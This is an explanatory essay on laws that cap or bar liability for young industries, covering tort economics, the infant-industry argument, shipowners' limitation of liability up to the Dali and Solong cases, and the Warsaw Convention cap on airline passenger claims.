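# Liability Shields for Young Industries, and Why They Last

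## What is a liability shield, and how is it meant to help a young industry?

A liability shield is any law that lets an industry pay less for the harm it causes than ordinary law would require. Legislatures have granted shields to shipowners, airlines, nuclear power companies, space launch firms, vaccine makers and internet services, often while the industry was young and investors or insurers hesitated to back it. Supporters generally argue that the public gains more from having the industry than it loses by going without full compensation. Some of these laws have ended, but others are still in force long after the industry matured. More recently, lawmakers have proposed similar protection for artificial intelligence developers.

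### What a lawsuit does

Most shields cut back tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury and collect money. *Removing Torts*, Grey's law review article on statutes that take such suits away, describes tort law as moving the cost of an injury from the person who suffered it to the party who created it. The payment compensates the victim, and the prospect of having to pay gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

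Grey adds that lawsuits also bring bad conduct to light. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability and offered victims a compensation fund if they gave up the right to sue. Fewer than ninety people chose to sue instead. The lack of lawsuits removed one of the main ways of investigating what had gone wrong, and the public commission that later studied the attacks made forty-one recommendations without specifically addressing the airlines' failures.

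Courts use two main rules to decide who pays for harm. Under strict liability, an injurer pays whenever it causes harm, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) compares the two with a simple model. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the size of the loss. The best x for society is the one that minimizes x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a firm that can pay L in full bears that whole sum itself, so it chooses the best x. Under negligence, it chooses the same x because it owes nothing if it takes the care the court expects.

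When good care does not prevent harm, strict liability puts the cost on the firm, while negligence leaves it with the victim. A firm under negligence may therefore carry on a dangerous activity more than the activity is worth. The size of a liability shield depends on which of these rules it replaces. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2003) dates the shift toward strict liability for defective products to the 1960s and notes that it made it easier for victims to recover damages. Some shields only undo that shift. Arizona's statute for blood banks, one of Grey's examples, blocks claims in strict liability and warranty.

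### The forms a shield takes

| Form | What the law does | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Sets a maximum sum that a defendant must pay, per victim or per accident | Victims, for everything above the maximum |
| Immunity | Bars a class of lawsuits altogether | Victims, unless they can sue someone else or have their own insurance |
| Safe harbor | Protects only defendants who meet stated conditions | Victims of firms that met the conditions |
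| Indemnity | Commits the government to pay claims in the defendant's place | Taxpayers |
| No-fault compensation fund | Pays injured people without proof that anyone was careless | Whoever finances the fund, and victims where awards fall short of court damages |
| Preemption | Overrides state law, including state lawsuits, with federal law | Victims whose only claim arose under state law |
| Time limit on suits | Bars claims after a set number of years | Victims whose injuries come or show up late |

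Preemption is the least familiar of these outside the United States. American tort law is almost entirely state law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tort Reform Legislation* (2010) explains, so to shield an industry nationwide, Congress has to displace the law of fifty states. The Service's later survey, *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020), notes that Congress can replace state law completely or set a federal minimum that states may exceed.

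Statutes usually combine several forms of shield. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, Congress capped the airlines' liability at their existing insurance, about $1.5 billion each for American and United, and created a no-fault compensation fund. Grey reports that 97 percent of those eligible filed with the fund. In 1976, to get a swine flu vaccine made quickly, Congress barred injured people from suing manufacturers and had them claim against the United States instead. Under some circumstances, the government could then sue the manufacturer to recover its money. That provision matters because an indemnity without it removes the manufacturer's reason to take care as well as its liability costs.

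How much victims lose also depends on what they receive in exchange. State workers' compensation laws, which spread in the early 1900s, took away employees' right to sue their employers but paid them without requiring proof of fault. Both workers and employers had pushed for this exchange. In 2020 and 2021, by contrast, thirty states shielded businesses from suits over exposure to COVID-19, and Grey notes that these laws offered injured people no substitute remedy.

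### What a cap does to a firm's arithmetic

If a firm's activity has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, its expected cost under strict liability is $100 million a year, provided it can pay. If a legislature then caps liability at $500 million per accident, the firm's expected cost drops to $5 million a year. The expected harm is still $100 million, and victims or taxpayers bear the other $95 million.

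Besides moving a cost from one party to another, the cap changes what the firm does. Suppose a precaution costing $20 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm, leaving society $30 million better off. An uncapped firm would adopt it, because its own expected bill would fall by the whole $50 million. The capped firm would save only $2.5 million, so it would not. The same is true under any cap below $4 billion, because the precaution saves the firm half a percent of the cap, and half a percent of $4 billion is $20 million.

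A negligence rule preserves the incentive to take care somewhat better when liability is capped. A firm that takes the required precaution escapes liability completely, whereas under strict liability it only lowers the odds of paying. With the same numbers, a firm under negligence would buy the precaution as long as the cap stood above $2 billion, half the threshold under strict liability. With a cap of $500 million, it wouldn't buy the precaution under either rule. Shavell proves more generally that the incentive to take care is stronger under negligence, so it remains sufficient at a lower ceiling on what the firm can lose.

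The cap also affects whether the firm operates at all. Suppose the activity is worth $40 million a year after all costs other than accidents. Under full strict liability, the firm would have to spend at least $70 million a year ($20 million on the precaution and $50 million in remaining expected liability), so it would stay out of the business. Under the cap, it expects to pay only $5 million, so it operates and makes $35 million a year, while society as a whole, including the firm, is $60 million a year worse off.

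These figures assume that only liability makes the firm careful. Regulators, customers and the cost of its own wrecked equipment may also make it careful, but estimating how much requires evidence beyond these figures.

### Bankruptcy is already a cap

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when its assets and insurance fall short of what it owes. Shavell's paper shows that such a defendant behaves as if a statute had capped its liability at the value of its assets. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, summarize the literature that followed as finding that whatever lets injurers escape liability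 leads to inefficient precaution.

This changes the comparison in the worked example. If the firm there has $2 billion and no insurance, its true expected liability before any statute is $20 million a year, and the precaution would save it only $10 million. It would already refuse. The cap makes its incentives worse, though by much less than a comparison with full liability suggests. If the firm has only $500 million, the cap changes nothing at all. A cap is therefore worth most to companies with a great deal to lose, which start-ups usually are not. (A start-up may still want one in order to attract a wealthy parent company, supplier or insurer whose own money would be exposed.)

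Poor defendants also don't insure themselves fully by choice. A person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of coverage spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have paid, so he may reasonably buy less or none. Governments can require coverage, which makes a firm account for the cost of the risk when it decides whether to operate. If insurers can observe how careful the firm is and price accordingly, the requirement also restores the incentive for care. Otherwise, it may make the firm less careful. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of insurance and might skip inspections it would have paid for with its own assets at stake.

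Other remedies also have drawbacks. Shavell (2005) returns to the idea of requiring anyone who engages in a dangerous activity to hold a minimum level of assets. As the earlier paper observes, this rule keeps out some firms that could easily pay the expected cost of their accidents but not the cost of the worst one. Direct safety regulation can force firms to take precautions but does not make them pay for the harm that still occurs.

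A liability cap can increase what victims collect if the law also requires firms to insure up to the cap. A firm with $50 million in assets and no insurance can pay victims only $50 million, but if a statute caps its liability at $500 million and requires it to insure for that amount, victims can collect ten times as much. Whether a given law is a gift to industry or a bargain with it therefore depends heavily on whether the cap came with such a requirement.

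### The infant-industry argument

One reason a legislature might relieve a firm of costs it imposes on others is the infant-industry argument, the case for temporary help to an industry that will later survive without it and repay the cost. Economists developed this argument for tariffs and subsidies long before anyone applied it to lawsuits.

Alexander Hamilton, the first US secretary of the treasury, made the case for helping young industries to Congress in 1791. In his *Report on Manufactures*, he answered the claim that capital finds its best use without government by listing the obstacles new industries faced: habit, fear of failure in untried ventures, competition from foreign producers who had already perfected the trade, and above all the subsidies that foreign governments paid those producers. He conceded that protection might raise prices for a while, but argued that they would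 fall permanently once domestic producers matured and competed with one another. He preferred to help through bounties, or cash subsidies, which he credited with reducing "the risks of loss, in the first attempts" (U.S. Treasury text). He considered bounties justified for new undertakings but nearly always questionable for long-established manufactures, because an industry that still needed help presumably had some inherent problem.

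The German economist Friedrich List came even closer to the logic of a liability shield in *National System of Political Economy* (1841). He called the losses from tariffs the price of a country's "industrial training" and described good protection as a guarantee against losses for people who put their capital and talent into new branches of industry. A cap on damages is the same kind of guarantee, limited to losses from legal claims.

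Investors may not pay for a young industry's training themselves, even when the community would gain from it, because they could never earn back the initial outlay. Sidgwick made this point in *The Principles of Political Economy*, and the argument still rests on it. Modern economists attribute the gap between public and private gains to learning that spills over from one firm to another. *When and How Should Infant Industries Be Protected?* (Melitz, 2005) models an industry whose costs fall as total output accumulates, with every domestic firm learning from every other firm's production. Each firm ignores the benefit to the others, so all of them produce too little. Applied to accidents, the argument would be that a pioneer pays for its own disasters while its rivals learn from them for free.

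### Two tests

John Stuart Mill supported free trade but accepted the argument, with limits. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, he allowed protection only where there was good reason to believe that the industry would in time "be able to dispense with it". He thought producers should never come to expect help beyond a fair trial. He wanted a strict time limit, with the protection shrinking during its later years, and compared the arrangement to a patent.

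An industry can become able to survive without protection and still never repay what the protection cost. Bastable (1891), in *Commerce of Nations*, therefore required advocates to show both that the industry would eventually survive on its own and that its eventual gains would exceed the earlier losses plus interest. Economists now call these two requirements the Mill–Bastable test.

The firm in the example shows how a shield can pass Mill's test but fail Bastable's. Under the cap, its activity costs society a net $60 million a year. Suppose that after ten years, experience cuts the accident risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Expected harm is now $10 million a year against an activity worth $40 million, so the firm can bear full liability and the legislature can repeal the cap, which meets Mill's test. At 5 percent interest, however, the ten years of losses have grown to about $755 million,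 while a gain of $30 million a year forever is worth $600 million, so the shield fails Bastable's test. It would have passed if the firm had reduced the risk by the same amount in eight years, because the losses would have come to about $573 million. Benefits to rival firms, or to customers beyond what they pay, would also count as gains and could allow the shield to pass even after ten years.

Nobody has such numbers when a bill is under debate. Melitz calls the test clear and intuitive but hard to apply, because costs and benefits both shift as the industry learns. Bastable worried more that the calculation would fall to a legislature exposed to "the influence of interested producers" and poorly equipped for the work. He also objected that people who introduce new processes should bear the risk of loss themselves, as "otherwise there would be no check on rash and improvident enterprises".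 That objection applies more strongly to liability shields than to tariffs, because a tariff on cloth raises its price, while a cap on damages can make accidents more frequent and concentrates the losses on the people who are hurt.

Even when an industry passes both tests, a liability cap may not be the best way to help it. Economists generally prefer a production subsidy to a tariff, Melitz notes, because the subsidy encourages producers without also distorting what consumers buy. Similarly, a legislature could pay a promising industry directly instead of capping its liability, which would leave its reasons for care intact. But subsidies are politically hard because they have to come out of a budget. Irwin (2004), in *The Aftermath of Hamilton's "Report on Manufactures"*, found that Congress turned down Hamilton's proposed bounties, a form of subsidy, and adopted nearly all of his tariffs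 within months. The British Economic Mission to Australia later recommended bounties for infant industries because their cost "can be exactly measured", and remarked that such industries tend to take a long time to grow up. A liability shield is among the hardest forms of public support to measure, because until there is an accident it may cost the treasury nothing and victims nothing that they can see.

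Supporters of protection disagreed about whether it had to end on schedule. List wanted a country coming out of import bans to lower its duties gradually, at rates set in advance, but he also held that no duty should fall so low as to endanger an existing industry. Under that rule, an industry that never matured would keep its protection indefinitely. Mill, by contrast, saw no remaining reason for the protection given by the English Navigation Laws, which had favored English ships over Dutch ones to maintain a supply of sailors for the navy. He thought the laws had probably been wise when Parliament passed them, but English shipping had since become as cheap as anyone's.

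## Why can shipowners still cap what they owe?

Parliament repealed the Navigation Laws in 1849, a year after Mill's book appeared, but it kept another privilege for shipowners, a liability cap it had first granted in 1733 to encourage the same trade. When a ship causes an accident, the cap often lets the owner limit its total payment to victims to a sum that depends on the ship. Shipowners in Britain and the United States were still invoking the cap in 2026.

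### From stolen gold to almost every claim

Before 1733, an English shipowner who was liable for a loss had to pay all of it. In *Boucher v Lawson*, a court applied that rule to an owner whose ship's master had stolen a cargo of gold bullion. *Limitation of Liability as a Risk Allocation Mechanism in Maritime Law* (MacKenzie, 2015) recounts that the decision outraged shipowners, who petitioned Parliament and complained that owners on the Continent had better terms.

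Sweden's maritime code of 1667 and a French ordinance of 1681 let an owner hand the ship over to the claimants and owe nothing more. In Holland, owners could lose only the ship and its freight, the money it earned by carrying cargo. Justice Bradley reviewed this history in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Norwich Company v. Wright* (1871) and cited the Dutch jurist Grotius's explanation that people would not invest in ships if a captain's conduct could cost them an indefinite amount.

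Parliament quickly passed an Act, which some authorities date to 1734. Its stated purpose, in the preamble, was to increase the number of ships and prevent "any discouragement to merchants" who might own them. If the master or crew stole cargo without the owner's knowledge or involvement, the owner now owed no more than the value of the ship and its freight.

That purpose resembles the infant-industry argument, but English shipping was hardly a new industry in 1733. The owners complained about foreign competitors, and their complaint would stay valid as long as other countries capped liability, however experienced the English owners became.

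Parliament then widened the cap in stages. In 1786, it extended the cap to robbery by outsiders and freed owners from liability for cargo lost in a fire. In 1813, it added losses from the crew's negligence and damage to other ships, so the cap now covered collisions. Later statutes replaced the ship's actual value with a fixed sum per ton, and from 1900 the cap covered damage to property or rights of any kind, on land or water. The main condition throughout was that the owner had not been personally at fault. By MacKenzie's count, English law took about 170 years to go from no limit to one that covered nearly every claim.

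Each extension also changed who bore the loss. A merchant whose gold disappeared had at least chosen the ship and could have insured the cargo, but the owner of a pier or another vessel that the ship ran into had not chosen the ship.

### How the American Act works

Congress adopted a cap in 1851, after two expensive fires. The steamboat *Lexington* burned on Long Island Sound in 1840, and the Supreme Court eventually held its owners liable for lost cargo. The packet ship *Henry Clay* then burned at a New York wharf with perhaps half a million dollars' worth of goods aboard, and its owners also lost in court. *The Infamous "Titanic" Law and the Key Bridge Collapse* (Patel, 2025) quotes an 1850 House report that repeated the English preamble almost word for word, adding "American" before "ships".

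Bradley explained the policy as a way to attract capital. The men daring enough to work ships had little money, he argued, and investors who had money already risked losing the ship. Corporate law protected people who invested in mines and factories, and he considered shipbuilding just as important to the public. The Act had no sunset or review clause.

A shipowner who wants the cap files a petition in federal court within six months of receiving a written claim, and deposits the capped sum or security for it. All other lawsuits over the accident then stop, and claimants must bring their claims in that court. The Congressional Research Service's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* (2024) explains that the claimants must first prove that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the accident. If they fail, the owner owes nothing. If they succeed, the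 owner must prove that the fault lay outside its "privity or knowledge", meaning roughly that the owner neither took part in it nor could have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

An owner who proves this pays no more than the value of the ship after the accident plus pending freight, which is what the ship earned on that voyage. The money forms a limitation fund, and the claimants share it in proportion to their losses.

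When the owner is a company, privity depends on what its managers knew. A navigation mistake by a competent captain does not normally prevent the company from using the cap. One court allowed the cap after a captain with a spotless record failed to keep a proper lookout and the fishing vessel hit an oil platform. Another court refused it after a freighter destroyed part of Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge and killed 35 people. The freighter's owner had failed to select and train a competent crew. Some crew members held invalid licenses, and the company had an unwritten policy of disobeying certain regulations.

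Courts often deny owners the cap, though less often than they used to. Stevenson, in *The Limitation of Liability Act and DIVE BOAT Act's Impacts*, cites a Maritime Law Association count in which owners obtained the cap in 14 of 57 cases between 1961 and 1976 and in 17 of 37 between 1982 and 1996. Even an owner who would probably lose on privity can use the risk of a capped award to push claimants to settle for less.

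### A wreck worth $2,500

The case that produced Bradley's opinion shows how small the fund can be. In April 1866, the steamer *City of Norwich* hit a schooner in Long Island Sound. The schooner sank with its cargo, and the steamer caught fire and sank with its own. The courts found the steamer at fault, and a trial court put the loss of the schooner and its cargo at $21,896. The steamer's owners asked the courts to cap what they owed. The Supreme Court held that the cap applied to collisions and was based on the ship's value after the accident. English courts used the value just before it.

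Judge Benedict of the District Court, E. D. New York, then approved a valuation of $2,500 in *In re Norwich & N. Y. Transp. Co* (1875). This was the value of the raised wreck minus the cost of raising it. He had no freight to add because the steamer never finished the voyage. The schooner's side would have recovered only about 11 cents on the dollar even as the sole claimants, and they had to share with everyone who had lost cargo on the steamer.

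The owners had collected $49,283 in fire insurance on the steamer, nearly twenty times the fund. Benedict let them keep it all, reasoning that the money came from their contracts with insurers and that the claimants were not parties to those contracts.

That ruling weakens one of the oldest defenses of the cap. The French commentator Valin, whom Bradley quoted, thought the prospect of losing the ship and freight was enough to make an owner choose a reliable captain. An owner whose ship is fully insured does not face that loss, although a bad record may raise the owner's premiums.

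The *Titanic* is the best-known case under the Act. After it sank in 1912, its British owner, the White Star Line, sought the American cap, and the Supreme Court held that a foreign owner could use it. The claims came to $16 million, and according to Patel, White Star settled them for $664,000, about 4 percent. In 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled nearly 120,000 tons of crude oil into the English Channel. Stevenson reports that its owner limited its liability in an American court to $50, the value of the only thing salvaged, a lifeboat.

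### Where Congress has cut the cap back

In the mid-1930s, after a fire on the liner *Morro Castle* killed more than 130 people, Congress added a minimum fund for death and injury claims involving seagoing ships. If the ordinary fund is too small, the owner must now provide at least $420 per ton for those claims. For a container ship of 95,000 tons, the minimum is about $40 million. In death and injury cases, the law also treats what the captain knew at the start of the voyage as the owner's knowledge, which makes the cap harder to obtain.

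Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990 in response to the *Exxon Valdez* disaster. The act's limits replace the 1851 formula for cleanup costs and damage from oil spills. Operators of larger vessels must also show in advance that they can pay up to those limits, which the 1851 law did not require.

In 2019, a fire on the *Conception*, a dive boat, killed 34 people off California and left the boat worthless. Even with the minimum of $420 a ton, the owner of a boat of less than 100 tons could have capped what it owed all the families together at under $42,000. In 2022, in the latest narrowing of the cap, Congress removed it for passenger vessels of that size on domestic voyages if they carry no more than 49 people overnight or 150 on day trips.

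Day-boat operators have been trying to get the cap back ever since, and their trade association is campaigning for a bill to restore it for day boats. Stevenson cites the association's reports that one Hawaiian operator's premium rose by $40,000 within weeks and that some operators now pay two to five times what they used to. These figures do not separate the effect of the new law from that of the fire itself, which may have changed how insurers judge the risk of dive boats.

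The exclusion covers more than tourist boats. In August 2026, a federal appeals court applied it to a 38-foot workboat that had run aground with eight dredging workers aboard (Clement, 2026, *In the Matter of the Petition of M/V MS Adalyn*). The workers' employer had hired the boat for $2,000 a day. The court held that this payment made the workers passengers for hire, so the boat's owners could not use the cap.

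### The tonnage conventions

Most other maritime countries base the cap on a ship's tonnage. Shipping crosses borders, so from the early twentieth century maritime lawyers tried to replace competing national systems with a single treaty based on the English model. Few countries joined a 1924 convention, and more joined one in 1957. The main treaty today is the 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims. A 1996 protocol raised its limits.

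Under the treaties that preceded the 1976 Convention, an owner's ordinary negligence could defeat the cap. The Convention's drafters made the cap far harder to break and in return set it higher, reasoning that insurers could cover more if they could count on the limit. They borrowed the wording of the new test for breaking the cap from the airline treaties.

| | United States | 1976 Convention with 1996 protocol |
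|---|---|---|
| Basis of the sum | Ship's value after the accident plus pending freight, with a per-ton minimum for deaths and injuries | Ship's tonnage |
| If the ship is a total loss | The fund for property claims can fall to zero | No change |
| What defeats the cap | Fault that the owner shared in or could have discovered | The owner's own intent to cause such loss, or recklessness while knowing it would probably happen |
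| Burden of proof | On the owner | On the claimants |

The United States has not joined. Part of the reason is that the Supreme Court read the Act in 1871 as following the Continental practice of surrendering the ship, and Congress has kept that formula. If the country joined, owners would also lose the right to limit their liability to the tiny fund left after a total loss, and claimants would lose the privity test, which has defeated the cap in more than half of the cases in the Maritime Law Association's count. These losses may help explain why neither side has forced the change.

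### The *Solong*

An English case from 2026 shows how well the convention's cap holds. On March 10, 2025, the container ship *Solong* ran at full speed into the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker anchored off the English coast. The tanker was carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel and had been visible on radar for over half an hour. A seaman on the *Solong* died, and in February 2026 a jury convicted the ship's master of gross negligence manslaughter.

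The tanker's owners argued that someone senior at the company that owned the *Solong* must have known how dangerously its master ran the ship. Baker (2026) rejected this as speculation in *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal* and struck out their defense without a trial. He also refused to let them continue the case in order to search the company's files for evidence. The master's conduct, however bad, could not break the cap because he was not the owner. The tanker's owners also could not rely on the "designated person ashore", the employee who links a ship to senior management on safety matters, because that job alone does not make someone the company's directing mind.

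Baker agreed with the tanker's owners on one point. The *Solong*'s owners had argued that a challenger must prove they foresaw a collision with that particular tanker, but he held that foreseeing a collision with another ship would be enough. This did not change the outcome. He relied on a 2021 resolution in which the treaty's member states called the cap "virtually unbreakable". Counsel had found only one English case in which claimants defeated the cap, and in that case the owner had arranged for his own ship to be sunk.

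All the claimants will share about $20 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision*. They might have had a better chance of breaking the cap in an American court, where the owner would have had to prove that it was not privy to the fault. But if the American cap had held, the fund for damage to the tanker would have been little more than the value of the wreck, because fire destroyed the *Solong*.

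### The *Dali*

On March 26, 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The collapse killed six construction workers and blocked most of the port. Six days later, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to clear them of liability or cap it at the ship's remaining value, which the parties later fixed at $43.7 million. The ship had been worth about $90 million before the crash, so the old English practice of valuing a ship just before the accident would have roughly doubled the cap.

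Maryland did not contest Grace Ocean's right to seek the cap, but it argued that Synergy, as a mere manager, could not use a law written for owners. The state said that Synergy did not employ the crew and had no financial exposure to claims. Synergy replied that it had taken over full responsibility for the ship and that Grace Ocean's insurance policies covered it too. In January 2026, Judge James Bredar found too many facts in dispute to rule either way and left the question for trial (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Without Limits?*, he was due to hear sixteen days of evidence from June 1, without a jury, on whether the companies had been negligent, whether the ship was unseaworthy, and whether the fault lay within their privity.

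The case settled first. The state's settlement was $2.25 billion, more than 51 times the cap the companies had sought, according to *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, May 12, 2026). The companies had already paid the federal government $102 million for clearing the channel. They also settled with the families of the dead workers for undisclosed sums, according to *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of Economic Loss Claims From Baltimore Bridge Collapse* (Simpson, 2026). In June, the parties agreed to delay the remaining claims.

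Because of the settlements, no court decided whether the companies could cap their liability, whether a manager can use the Act at all, or whether anyone ashore should have found the loose wire that federal investigators blamed for the blackout. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and future claimants will have no precedent to cite. A criminal trial over the collapse, scheduled for October 2027, may establish more of the facts, but the court will not rule on the cap.

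It's also hard to tell from the settlement how much the cap was worth to the companies. Maryland said it had examined their resources, including insurance limits, and obtained as much as it could. The Act may have saved them little if insurance was the real limit, but a great deal if they paid less because they had some chance of winning in June. The *Titanic*'s claimants settled under the same Act for a small fraction of their losses, so the strength of the evidence and the money available probably matter at least as much as the formula.

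Many people who lost money when the bridge fell will get nothing, for reasons unrelated to the liability cap. In August, Bredar dismissed most of the remaining economic claims, including those of longshoremen who lost work and a shipping company whose vessels could not reach their berth. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* traces the ruling to *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision that bars claimants from recovering purely economic losses unless their own property was damaged. Baltimore may still sue over a water main under the harbor. The rule is part of ordinary maritime law and protects other defendants as well as shipowners, so repealing the 1851 Act would not have helped these claimants.

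The disaster did not change the statute either. A bill introduced in August 2024 would have raised the cap for foreign ships to up to ten times the value of the vessel and cargo, while keeping it the same for American ships. The bill expired when that Congress ended. Ten times the *Dali*'s cap would have been $437 million, less than a fifth of Maryland's settlement. An earlier bill, which would have repealed the core of the Act, passed the House in 2010, the year of the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, but did not pass the Senate.

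### Do the old reasons still hold?

MacKenzie reviews six justifications for the cap identified by the English judge Lord Mustill. One was that the shipowner and the cargo owners had joined in a common venture and should share its risks. Another was that a cargo could be worth far more than the ship, so full liability would have put most of a total loss on the shipowner. Mustill also noted that the cap had developed alongside limited liability for company shareholders, and that it attracted investors who would otherwise have risked their whole fortunes. It also seemed unfair to ruin an owner who could do nothing once the ship had left the dock. The most recent argument is that the cap keeps shipowners in business and freight rates down, which benefits everyone who uses goods carried by ship.

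Mustill thought that only this last argument had survived, and observed that a growing number of people no longer found it self-evident. MacKenzie largely agrees. Investors can now put each ship in its own company, and owners can reach a captain at any hour. The victims of an accident now include fishermen and tourist businesses with no stake in the voyage, and a ship's size is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

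He concedes that companies everywhere now have limited liability, so the shipping cap is less unusual than it once was. Repeal might therefore also change less than its supporters hope. An owner with one ship and few other assets is already judgment-proof against a large claim, as in Shavell's model, so the cap mostly affects what the owner's insurers pay.

In *Ships Are Different*, Steel defends the cap and treats much of the hostility to it as a matter of fashion. He concedes that the American version invites criticism, because the fund shrinks as the catastrophe grows. He also takes up Mustill's idea of a "closed" situation, in which shipowners, charterers, cargo owners and their insurers have each agreed by contract to carry part of the risk. Among such parties, the cap is one term of a bargain, and abolishing it would largely move premiums from one policy to another. This reasoning is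 persuasive for lost cargo, but it doesn't cover the men working on the Key Bridge, who had not agreed to carry any of the risk.

Defenders of the cap argue that insurers price marine policies on the assumption that the cap applies, so repeal would raise premiums. Stevenson quotes a 1979 estimate that liability premiums would rise by 25 to 30 percent. If that is right, the cap saves shipowners between a fifth and a quarter of what full coverage would cost. Victims and their own insurers already bear most of that cost, so most of it would not be new to society. The better argument, which underlies the 1976 Convention, is that a dependable limit lets insurers offer more coverage and so leaves more money for victims. The *Dali* settlement raises some doubt about this, since the companies found $2.25 billion for Maryland even though their cap was open to challenge.

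The 1851 Act is poorly suited to promoting American shipping because it offers the same cap to foreign owners. The *Dali*, for example, had a Singaporean owner and a South Korean builder. Even so, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs considers repeal unlikely, and it sees the aims of 1851 in a recent executive order on restoring American maritime power and in a pending shipbuilding bill.

MacKenzie doubts that anyone starting afresh would design the present system, but he thinks it will probably survive, first because the industry has arranged its business and insurance around the cap, and second because a uniform international rule has advantages over a different one in every country. The American experience fits the first reason better. Congress was willing to disrupt insurance arrangements for small boats on domestic voyages, where foreign competition hardly matters, but dive-boat operators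 protested as soon as it did. Uniformity is a good reason for the United States to have some kind of cap, but not to keep its current formula, which differs from everyone else's.

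## How did airlines lose their cap on passenger claims?

Airlines also had an international cap, dating from 1929, on what they owed for each passenger killed or injured on an international flight. Governments raised the limit, lawyers looked for ways around it, and the airlines themselves waived it in the 1990s. The treaty that now covers most international flights sets no maximum for death and injury claims.

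### The bargain of 1929

The cap came from the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on tickets, baggage and accidents. Passengers did not have to prove that the airline had been careless, because courts presumed it was at fault unless it proved that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the harm or that it had been impossible to take them. In return, the airline owed each passenger at most 125,000 gold francs, about $8,300 when the United States joined in 1934.

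A passenger could break the cap by proving "wilful misconduct", which roughly meant that the airline's staff did something they knew was likely to injure someone, or recklessly ignored the danger. The treaty also let an airline and a passenger agree to a higher limit by special contract. Airlines later used that clause to raise the cap and finally to give it up.

The US appeals court opinion *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of September 1, 1983* lists two goals behind the treaty: uniform rules for flights between countries with different laws, and a limit on liability to help a new industry attract capital. The second goal is almost exactly the infant-industry argument, and it fit airlines in 1929 much better than English shipping in 1733. The best planes cruised at 125 miles an hour, and US airlines had carried only 52,934 passengers in 1928. *A 73-Year Odyssey* (Rapoport and Ephraimson-Abt,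 2002) quotes a Supreme Court passage explaining that, without a limit, investors might be "scared away by the fear of a single catastrophic accident".

Secretary of State Cordell Hull gave the Senate different reasons for the cap in 1934, which the Fifth Circuit reproduced in *Bates Block et al., Appellants, v. Compagnie Nationale Air France, Appellee* (1967). He said a limit would give airlines "a more definite and equitable basis on which to obtain insurance rates", and he expected passengers to benefit from lower fares and fewer lawsuits. These reasons did not depend on the industry being young, so they could justify keeping the cap forever.

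Passengers had little say in the US decision to join the Warsaw Convention. Wright's *The Warsaw Convention's Damages Limitations* (1957) quotes a Commerce Department letter reporting that every US airline flying abroad strongly favored the treaty and that no airline opposed it. Wright adds that officials appear to have turned down requests from the traveling public to be heard. The Senate approved the treaty by voice vote, without hearings, a report or debate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Elisa Chan, et al., Petitioners v. Korean Air Lines, Ltd* (1987). The treaty had no sunset clause and no schedule for reviewing the cap, although any country could withdraw on six months' notice.

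Passengers and their families bore most of the loss above the cap. In 1962, an Air France jet crashed at Orly airport in Paris, killing all 122 passengers, members of the Atlanta Art Association. Families of 62 of them sued in the United States, arguing that the treaty did not cover charter flights. The Fifth Circuit held that it did, which limited each claim to $8,291.87 and the total for the 62 deaths to about $514,000.

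The cap protected only the airline, so victims could also sue the US government or the aircraft's manufacturer (Congress gave makers of small aircraft their own shield in 1994). The Department of Justice acknowledged that the airlines' cap could therefore affect how much the government had to pay.

### An infant industry no longer

Wright, a lawyer at the US Labor Department writing in a personal capacity, argued in 1957 that airlines no longer needed the cap, which he called their "principal gift". According to government statistics he cited, the number of international passengers rose from 11,472 in 1929 to 3,415,000 in 1955, a nearly 300-fold increase. Pan American had begun with a 90-mile route between Key West and Havana and by then served more than fifty countries. Airlines could sell shares easily, and several paid dividends.

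This growth shows that by the 1950s airlines could attract capital, which the cap was meant to help them do. It does not show that the cap had worked, because domestic American airlines also grew without the treaty's protection. In 1955 they flew about three times as many passenger-miles as the railroads carried.

The airlines' lawyers replied that the cap was a fair exchange, because passengers no longer had to prove negligence. Wright answered that most American courts already inferred negligence from a plane crash, so American passengers had given up full damages for something they largely had. Defenders also noted that courts in some countries awarded less than the treaty allowed. A government committee had heard in 1956 that recoveries were limited to $256 in Italy and $3,509 in Sweden. Wright did not vouch for these figures, and he knew of much larger awards in some of the countries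 listed. If the figures were even roughly right, they help explain why other governments saw less wrong with the cap than the United States did.

In theory, the exception for wilful misconduct protected victims of the worst conduct, but Wright counted only two cases in 27 years in which anyone had proved such misconduct.

### The United States threatens to leave

Governments had already agreed to one increase. At a conference in The Hague in 1955, the United States wanted a limit of at least $25,000, while a large majority of delegations favored $13,300. They compromised on $16,600, double the old limit, as the Second Circuit's *Reed v. Wiser* (1977) recounts. The Hague Protocol took effect in 1963, but only between countries that had ratified it. The United States had not ratified it, because it considered the new limit too low.

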